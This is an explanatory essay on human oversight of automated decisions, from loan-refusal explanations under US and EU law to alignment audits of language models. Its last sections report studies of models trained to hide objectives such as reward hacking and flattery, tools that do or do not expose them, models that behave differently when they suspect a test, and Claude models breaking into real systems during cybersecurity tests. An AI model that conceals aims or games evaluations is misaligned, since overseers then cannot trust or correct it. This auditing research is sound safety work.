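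In terms of the four conditions, the clear model showed people more but left them less attention for judging what they saw. The participants weren't loan officers, so professionals may do better. But Krishna and colleagues cite evidence that even data scientists understand explanation tools poorly and struggle to find faults in models with them. Explanations can also be designed to mislead.

A bank that wants to know whether explanations help its reviewers has to measure how many of the model's errors they catch, because overall accuracy can rise even when reviewers catch fewer. Suppose a model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applications. Without explanations, reviewers correct 40 of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overturn 30 of the right ones, leaving 90 errors. With explanations, they trust the model more, so they correct only 25 wrong decisions and overturn only 10 right ones, leaving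 85 errors. Accuracy has improved slightly, but reviewers now miss 75 of the model's mistakes instead of 60.

Krishna and colleagues' user study can't settle the matter, because they told participants to assume that the model's prediction was correct. The study tested how participants chose between explanations, but not whether they could detect a wrong prediction.

Software can produce ten thousand explanations almost as easily as ten, but a reviewer has to read them one at a time. Each applicant reads only one and knows the facts in it better than anyone at the bank. Applicants therefore have the time, and often the knowledge, to spot an error in their data, although only the bank can reverse the decision.

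### Reasons for refusal in US law

US law has long required lenders to explain refusals, whether a person or a program made them. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. It isn't enough to cite internal standards or a failed credit score, as America's Credit Unions explains in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

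*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the reasons given for refusing a loan to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason. For example, it must disclose "age of automobile" if that was a reason, even when the applicant can't see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

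But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The applicant in the example could receive a lawful letter listing income and delinquent obligations, and never learn that fixing either one would have been enough for approval.

If a scoring system led to the refusal, the lender can choose the reasons in several ways. It may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Here too, the choice of comparison group can change the answer. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for repayment record. People who barely passed average 30 and 25, so the applicant falls 10 points short on income and 15 on repayment record. All applicants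 average 35 and 22, so the larger shortfall is now income, at 15 points against 12. With dozens of factors and room for only four reasons, the comparison group can determine which reasons the applicant is given.

For a scorecard that adds up points, SHAP gives exactly the shortfalls from the average of all applicants, so it selects the same reasons as the second method. This equivalence doesn't hold for models in which inputs interact. The commentary accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but it doesn't explain how a lender should test this for a complex model.

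The commentary also covers decisions that combine a model's score with an employee's judgment. If an application passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses it, the reasons given must come from what the employee reviewed. If the score falls in a grey area and the employee refuses the application after a further assessment, the reasons must come from both stages.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with decisions based on complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB's position was that lenders could not excuse noncompliance by claiming their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists this circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with another on the use of sample forms. The regulation and its commentary still require accurate and specific reasons, with no exception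 for opaque models. Lenders therefore still may not guess at the reasons, although they no longer have the circular's clear statement of how the rule applies to AI.

The rules for auditing patterns have changed more. On 21 July 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, as the law firm Cooley describes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a practice could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than others, even if the lender hadn't intended it. An auditor can therefore no longer show a breach of this regulation from unequal refusal rates alone. The Fair Housing Act and state laws on unintended effects remain unchanged, according to KPMG (2026), so the same evidence can still matter for a mortgage.

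Colorado will also require banks, from 1 January 2027, to disclose their use of AI, show refused customers all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Seeing the data would help an applicant mistaken for someone else more than any feature attribution could.

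### A ten-euro phone contract

European law requires a fuller explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman known as CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, using her right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

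Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it supplied also showed that CK had very good credit, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had broken the law, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act, and CK went back to court.

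An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the firm disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The firm would also hand over scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could verify the disclosed information.

The Court of Justice held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, and a system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The explanation is meant to let people contest the decision, which the GDPR allows them to do alongside asking for human intervention.

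The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The refused borrower might learn that either a higher income or a clear repayment record would have led to approval, which is more than a US letter has to disclose. A list of Shapley values would fit the ruling less well, since it is hard to understand without training and doesn't show what would have changed the outcome.

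The Vienna court had also worried that companies could give false explanations if nobody could verify them. The Court of Justice answered that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it obtained the actual result and why it differed from the one it gave CK. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. This arrangement is sensible because the applicant gets an explanation short enough to use, and an authority that can demand the underlying records can check its accuracy if it is disputed.

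CK relied on a right that covers decisions based solely on automated processing. For consumer loans, a revised EU directive that applies from 20 November 2026 requires a clear explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Under the directive, a bank must explain a model's refusals even if an employee signs off on them.

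## Credit scores and the European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts the fully automated decisions that CK's right to an explanation covered. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. A company may still automate these decisions if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must then be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

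Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a bank can argue that a person decided if an employee reads a program's recommendation to refuse a loan and clicks "refuse". Applicants with a nominal reviewer may be worse off than applicants with none, because they get no real review and also lose the right to ask for one. Under guidance from 2018, oversight must be "meaningful" to take a decision outside the rule, as Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) note in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, but a refused applicant can't see how long the employee spent on the application.

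### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but claimed the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

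The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might be unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court therefore asked whether producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

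The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), ruled that it is. The Court checked three conditions:

- **There must be a decision.** The Court held that this term is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software produced the score without human involvement.
- **It must affect the person significantly.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

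A bank employee's signature therefore doesn't exempt such a score from Article 22, because the automated decision has already happened by the time the employee sees the score. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions even if nobody objects, so SCHUFA's scoring was lawful only if an exception covered it. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to settle whether German law provided one. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German rule regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

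The ruling depends on lenders drawing strongly on the score, a fact the Court took from the Wiesbaden court's description (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A bank that refuses 990 of 1,000 low-scoring applicants clearly draws strongly on the score, but this is much less clear if it refuses 700, and the judgment sets no threshold. The refusal rate is also a poor measure of how well the bank's staff review applications. Careful reviewers might agree with an accurate score 99% of the time, while a bank could lower its refusal rate by approving some low-scoring applicants at random.

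### What the AI Act requires

The GDPR restricts decisions made without people, whereas the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee certain systems. Its Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the European Commission's published text of *Article 14*, an overseer must be able to:

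- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override the output;
- stop the system.

These abilities correspond to sight, judgement and power, three of the four conditions for effective oversight. The list omits the fourth, time, which depends mostly on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A court could read "support" to include enough time for each case, but this isn't explicit in the article.

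Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find a mismatch in this division of duties. Automation bias depends on the screen design and instructions, which the provider controls, but also on workload, training and whether overseers have to answer for their decisions, which the deployer controls. Yet the Act mentions the bias only in the provider's duty. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should have a matching duty for the causes they control, which is a plausible reading of the Act but not an explicit rule.

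Some providers might also treat the duty as merely a requirement to print a warning in the manual. Others may design screens that encourage people to reject the system's suggestions, since the Act mentions the danger of relying on a system too much but not of relying on it too little. People using those screens could then deny loans to applicants whom the system had rightly approved.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for. These uses include credit assessment and employment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety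 rules, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, even if the provider sold only one before the duties started. A private bank could therefore install an old scoring system in 2029 without any of these oversight duties, if the system's design had not changed significantly.

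### Proving that an overseer was biased

Even once the duty applies, regulators will find it hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier consider how to prove that an overseer lacked it. The best evidence would be that automation bias occurred, but a single wrong approval doesn't show this, since careful people also make mistakes. Psychologists detect the bias in experiments with many decisions, but recreating a workplace for a court case would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts will have to rely on experts who examine the records. For example, time stamps might show that a reviewer confirmed 300 refusals in an hour, or one every 12 seconds.

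It is also hard to establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Suppose two reviewers each uphold 98% of a system's refusals. In the first system, 2% of refusals are wrong, and the reviewer catches them all. In the second, 10% are wrong, and the reviewer catches only a fifth of them. Because both reviewers uphold the same share, telling them apart requires knowing which refusals were wrong.

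People may disagree about what counts as a fairness error. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which breaks the promise. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer could reasonably see no unfairness. The provider's threshold doesn't settle the legal question, because EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics.

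A deployer could avoid part of this problem by mixing test cases with known errors into the reviewer's queue. If a reviewer catches 10 of 50 planted errors, the true detection rate is probably between 11% and 33%, which is poor even at the upper end. Such tests work for factual errors, such as another person's debts in the file, but not for disputes about what is fair.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the AI Act refer to the latest research on automation bias. They also want courts to read Article 14 as requiring measures that reduce the bias. That would be an improvement, because a regulator could ask for detection rates instead of evidence about what reviewers were thinking.

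### The Commission's experiment

The European Commission's research centre tested whether experienced professionals would correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) report the results in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. The experiment had three stages:

1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. They also received a loan worth €4.30, which the researchers tripled, and decided how much to pay back.
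2. The researchers trained models to predict who would perform well. "Generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. "Fair" models left out gender and nationality.
3. That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw a fair model's grades and 477 saw a generic model's.

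The professionals earned more if the people they chose solved more sums or repaid more money. About 95% of them managed other employees, and 44% had more than five years' experience. They also had unusually good information about the AI. The researchers warned those given a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how each characteristic affected the grade, so a user could see a double minus next to "Female".

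*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper on the experiment, reports that professionals who decided alone tended to favour women over men and Germans over Italians. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Professionals who saw these models' grades favoured men and discriminated against Italians. With the fair models, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. The professionals were no more likely to follow a fair model than a generic one.

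Even when the model graded one applicant two points higher overall, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

This matters for Article 14, which names only automation bias. The professionals departed from the grades nearly half the time, yet the generic models still turned a preference for women into one for men. A regulator looking only for rubber-stamping would have found nothing wrong. The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one, so human bias and machine bias both affected the result. The thirteen participants who were interviewed afterwards generally put their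 employers' interests ahead of their own views of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

The experiment has limits as a test of oversight. The professionals saw only the facts that a generic model used, so they had little independent evidence to correct it with. A loan officer who can phone an applicant or check a payslip might do better. The participants were also choosing between strangers for small sums, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had chosen well. But the warnings didn't prevent discrimination, even though they were clearer than those most real reviewers are likely to get.

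### How much the person can ask and change

"Human oversight" can mean anything from a stop button to a long exchange with the system. Chiodo and colleagues classify these arrangements using computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. An *oracle machine* is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. Here the AI system is the program and the person is the oracle. A question is a *real query* if the answer can change which results are still possible. Being able to stop the program doesn't count as a real query.

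| Arrangement | Real queries | Equivalent in computability theory | In a loan decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Total function: the result doesn't depend on the person | The program refuses the loan, and the reviewer can only confirm or stop |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the result | Many-one reduction | The reviewer reads the score and the file, then decides |
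| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | Turing reduction | The program asks whether the arrears really belong to the applicant, recalculates, and asks further questions |

In the loan example, trivial monitoring offers little because stopping the program leaves the applicant without a loan, just as a refusal would. This classification also differs from the distinction between *in* and *on* the loop, because a person who must approve every result but can't change any of them is in the loop yet does only trivial monitoring.

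Chiodo and colleagues use SCHUFA to show how an arrangement can be one type formally and another in practice. The banks made the final decision, which made it formally an endpoint action, but they almost always followed the score, so the Court treated it like trivial monitoring. They suggest that an involved interaction would have countered automation bias, and they want the law to encourage such arrangements. They don't test this experimentally, and they acknowledge that a person who answers many questions may get tired or answer superficially.

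More questions also take more time. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities, and answering them is far easier than choosing from a list of a million. But at ten seconds each, they take more than three minutes per application. For 10,000 applications, that is about 556 hours of work, compared with 28 hours at ten seconds per application.

The type of arrangement also affects who is responsible when something goes wrong. After an endpoint action, the person who made the decision is easy to identify but may not have known how the system reached its recommendation. An involved interaction reveals more of the process but makes it harder to tell which answer or calculation led to the refusal. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. Good records could reduce it by letting an investigator change one answer and run the program again, though this is harder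 if the new answer triggers questions the reviewer never answered.

The person easiest to identify may not be the one most at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while driving itself. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before it. The operator, who had allegedly been looking at a phone, faced criminal and civil liability. Chiodo and colleagues worry that human oversight can protect companies in this way. They suggest learning from British asbestos cases in which several employers had exposed a worker to the fibres and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the disease. The courts made each employer liable according to its share of the exposure. A similar rule for credit might divide liability for a wrongful refusal between the bank and the company that supplied the score.

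### Evidence before oversight

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that oversight rules can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make faulty systems easier to adopt, because they make the systems seem legitimate without making them safer. An agency can answer objections to an algorithm by promising that a person will review its output, and when the algorithm causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

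Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one for that kind of decision at all, and show by experiment or other evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. Private lenders have no equivalent of this last step, though a regulator could still require the same kind of evidence from them.

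Chiodo and colleagues share Green's concern about token oversight, but argue that well-designed oversight may work. They want to give the person more scope to ask questions and make changes. Nobody will know whether this design works until someone tests it.

European law could also meet much of Green's demand if regulators take the word "effective" seriously. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines effective oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). Under that definition, a bank that has never measured how its reviewers affect outcomes can't claim effective oversight. But the definition doesn't specify who must measure this, or whether they must do so before the system goes into use.

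A stronger objection is that waiting for evidence does harm, because people also make unfair decisions without AI. In the Commission's experiment, professionals who decided alone discriminated by gender, and those with a fair model did not. Keeping such a model out of use until there was evidence that its oversight worked would have prolonged the discrimination. Evaluations should therefore compare the decisions of a system and its reviewers with those people would otherwise have made, rather than with a perfect standard.

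Despite evidence that routine review fails, human review may still work when people request it. Under the GDPR, people can contest certain automated decisions, and a reviewer then looks only at the contested cases. If 200 of 10,000 refused applicants object, reviewing each case for half an hour takes 100 hours. These applicants can also correct errors in their data, but this kind of review misses people who don't know that they can object. Like the explanation of a single refusal, it also can't reveal a pattern of discrimination.

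## Auditing language models that hide an aim

An *alignment audit* checks whether a language model has an aim its developer did not intend. Unlike a review of a disputed loan refusal, it usually starts without a particular decision to examine, and the auditor does not know what such an aim might be. Asking the model may only produce a denial. Feature attribution helps little because it explains one output at a time, and each output may look harmless.

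Auditors can use *black-box* tools, which work only with the model's inputs and outputs, or *white-box* tools, which read or change its internal activity.

### A game with a known answer

Judging an audit requires knowing what it should have found. In an *auditing game*, one group gives a model a hidden aim, and a second group tries to discover it without being told what it is. The second group's findings can then be compared with the known aim, just as a loan reviewer can be tested by planting known errors in their queue.

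In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four teams of human auditors tried to find a language model's hidden aim. The aim was reward hacking, or earning high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend. The researchers also trained the model to conceal this aim from people who tried to draw it out. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

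The 2025 study also introduced a way around the concealment, in which an auditor makes the model write the next user message. A chatbot learns to hide information when it writes as the assistant, but the same network can also write the user's turns, and that text may reveal what was hidden.

Three successes in four attempts show that people can find a hidden aim, but four attempts are too few to estimate how often they will. Even if the teams had been equally skilled and equipped, the result would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The game is hard to repeat because each round needs new auditors who haven't heard the answer. Success also depends on what the model hides. In another game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

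### Turning activity into readable features

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list seldom corresponds to one idea, so reading the list directly tells an auditor very little. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a combination of *features*, most of which are zero for any given text. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe it with two equations:

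f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation and f holds the strength of each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second equation rebuilds the activation from the active features, and x̂ is the result. The weights W and offsets b come from training, which in a common version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

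Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 1), and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If the encoder uses the same directions and no offsets, the feature strengths are 3, 1 and −4, and ReLU turns the −4 into zero. The reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), which equals the original activation. If the first feature responds to text about regulation and the second to criticism, an auditor can read the activation as "mostly regulation, some criticism".

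Real autoencoders are far larger. The one that Kim and colleagues studied rewrites 3,584 numbers from Google's open model Gemma-2-9b as 16,384 features. Fewer than 1% of an autoencoder's features are typically active at once, or at most 163 in this one.

The features come without names, so a researcher names one by reading passages that activate it and looking for what they share. A feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" seems to represent mathematics, and one that responds to "freind" and "adress" seems to represent spelling mistakes. Autoencoders often have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, so researchers usually have one language model propose the labels and another score them. The scoring model tries to use each label to distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that don't.

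### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They made versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. One version always flattered the user, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

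The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, training some models on sample conversations that displayed it and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown it. At first, the models often revealed the behaviour when asked directly. The researchers therefore collected these answers, had another model rewrite them to remove the secret, and trained the target models on the rewritten versions. A stronger version of this training also penalised the original answers. Combining fourteen behaviours, two teaching methods and two strengths of concealment produced 56 models.

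Each investigation then ran as follows:

1. The investigator, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned the target model by chat, in most configurations with one additional tool.
2. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour.
3. Another language model checked whether any of the ten was right.

The researchers ran the investigation 16 times for each combination of model and tool, or 896 times per tool. Across the 13 tool configurations, that comes to more than 11,600 investigations, too many for human auditors to carry out.

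| What the investigator had | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user-turn sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty" steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue raw text without the chat format. Prefilling makes the model begin its answer with words the investigator chooses. The helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results together. Without it, none of the three methods in the table beat chat alone.

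White-box tools helped with only some models. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training, they raised investigators' average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. After the stronger concealment training, investigators with white-box tools did slightly worse than those with chat alone.

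Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when specific laws were mentioned. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight. But prefilling with a helper succeeded in 15, so the investigator did not need to look inside the model to find this behaviour.

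The 58% figure is probably too optimistic for a real audit. Text completion with a helper found 87% of behaviours in document-trained models with weaker concealment and 83% with stronger concealment, but it gained much less on models trained on conversations. Asking the document-trained models to continue a text may simply have led them to repeat the documents that taught them the behaviour. A model that picks up an unwanted aim by accident may never have read a description of it. On conversation-trained models with strong concealment, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of their models most resembles a future one with a real hidden aim.

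Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often an investigator misses one, but not how often it would wrongly flag a harmless model. A real auditor needs to know both rates, especially if most models have nothing serious to find.

### Evidence that goes unused

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*, and their run records show how it arises.

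In two thirds of the runs where the agent could use plain text completion, it never did. When it could prefill the target's response, it often used words the target would probably have written anyway, which reveals nothing new.

Other tools distracted the agent from more useful work. Investigators who read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions, and half of them spent those questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They identified the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone, but identified the model with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 with chat alone. Honesty steering, which changes the target's internal activity to make it more candid, caused the target to admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator then followed these false leads.

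The agent sometimes failed to understand the evidence its tools gave it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this pattern directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

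In the terms used for human overseers, the agents had sight but lacked judgement. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger investigator would be more likely to try its tools and follow up on what they show. It might still struggle with noisy evidence, because thinking of the right guess about a hidden aim is much harder than checking one.

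In the AI regulation case, 16 runs with chat alone produced 160 predictions, and only one run's list contained the right answer. AuditBench counts that run as a success because a program checks the list against the known answer. A developer's staff wouldn't have that answer and would have to recognise it among the other predictions.

### Experts correcting the labels

People can also check the evidence before an agent uses it. The automatic labels on an autoencoder's features need this check because one language model writes them, another approves them, and there are no known correct labels to compare them with. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a program that lets experts examine the labels, and tested it with three interpretability researchers.

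For each feature, the experts could read passages that activate it, labels from three language models, and scores for each label. They decided whether the labels were right and, if not, what had gone wrong. Some labels missed a topic or spelling pattern that the passages shared. In other cases the problem was the feature itself, which responded to unrelated passages or split one idea arbitrarily with another feature. One feature responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another responded to "state". Each had an accurate label, and an expert noticed the odd split only by comparing them.

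Each expert made between 138 and 168 judgements in roughly two hours. Reading all 16,384 features at a minute each would take 273 hours, so a classifier trained on each expert's judgements labelled the rest. The classifiers were less accurate, with a macro-F1 of 0.23 to 0.29 on a reference set of 233 features, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own judgements. When each expert's judgements were combined with their classifier's labels, the results scored 0.37 to 0.41, hardly better than the 0.36 of a simple rule that used the automatic scores and no human judgement.

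The experts were much better than the automatic rule at recognising features that responded to unrelated passages. They recognised 67–87% of these features, while the rule recognised 10% and rated 58% of them well explained. An auditor who trusted the automatic scores would therefore have read meaning into many features that have none. By the experts' final counts, such features made up 43–46% of the set, though the classifiers supplied most of those labels and the share is a rough estimate.

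Combining all three experts raised macro-F1 to 0.62. But the reference set included only features that at least one expert had judged by hand, so this result does not apply to the other 16,000. The reference labels may also be biased towards Claude Opus 4.8's view, because one of the paper's authors decided them after reading the model's reasons for its own labels.

The study found a similar influence on one expert, who read the language models' shared description of a feature before looking at the passages. For one feature, the description was "missing". The expert searched for that idea, found few matches and marked the label as inadequate. On a closer look later, the expert saw that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The same happened with two more features. The other two experts usually read the passages first and made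 no such reversals.

Kim and colleagues call this anchoring, but three features in one person's session are weak evidence for it. The example also differs from the usual picture of automation bias, because the expert overcorrected, looking too literally for the suggested word and rejecting a correct label. Hiding the suggestion until the expert has formed an opinion would guard against both wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting labels, and would take little effort. It can't always work, though, because for one feature an expert who started with the passages could find no pattern and took a first idea from the models' description.

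### People at the end of the line

The three experts read the raw evidence themselves, but when developers audit their own models now, AI agents do most of that reading and report their findings to people. OpenAI runs fixed tests, monitors its models during training and internal use, and has auditing agents search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

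Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports the results of the model's safety tests. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains part of the process behind them. An AI investigator with white-box tools reviews the transcript of each audit conversation. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for traits such as awareness of being tested. The system card gives the percentage of transcripts that score 6 or higher, a figure that depends on two models' readings of a third.

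Auditors can use AI to review transcripts when there are too many for people to read. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, because a mistake had connected the tests to the internet. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan for signs such as web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. At one minute per transcript, this review would have taken people about 153,000 hours, or a year's work for 77 people.

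An earlier, smaller search had shown the risk of relying on AI agents. It covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the agents running it missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found that set, and a fourth incident in it, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group. The larger search identified all four incidents again and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but Claude was reviewing other Claude models, and if it shares their blind spots, it could have missed the same kind of problem throughout the 9.2 million transcripts. Having people read a random sample, including transcripts the first scan did not flag, would give an independent estimate of what the search misses.

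### When the model suspects a test

An audit assumes that a model behaves the same way in the test as it would in use, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a version of Mythos 5.2 it tested before release considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

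A clean result can be much weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test scenarios. If the scenarios are typical, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%. But if the model suspects a test in 960 of them and would misbehave only when it suspects nothing, only the other 40 provide evidence. Forty clean results are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to about 7% when the model does not suspect a test.

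AISI's figure doesn't establish this bad case, because a model can consider that it is being tested, dismiss the idea, and act as it would have anyway. Anthropic's own measure is more relevant, since a score of 6 or higher means that the model's internal activity connects its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three recent Claude models. But, as cheema objects, the system card gives little idea of how, or how much, those choices changed. A model that becomes more careful in tests will look safer than it is, while one that thinks nothing is real may become more reckless and look more dangerous than it is.

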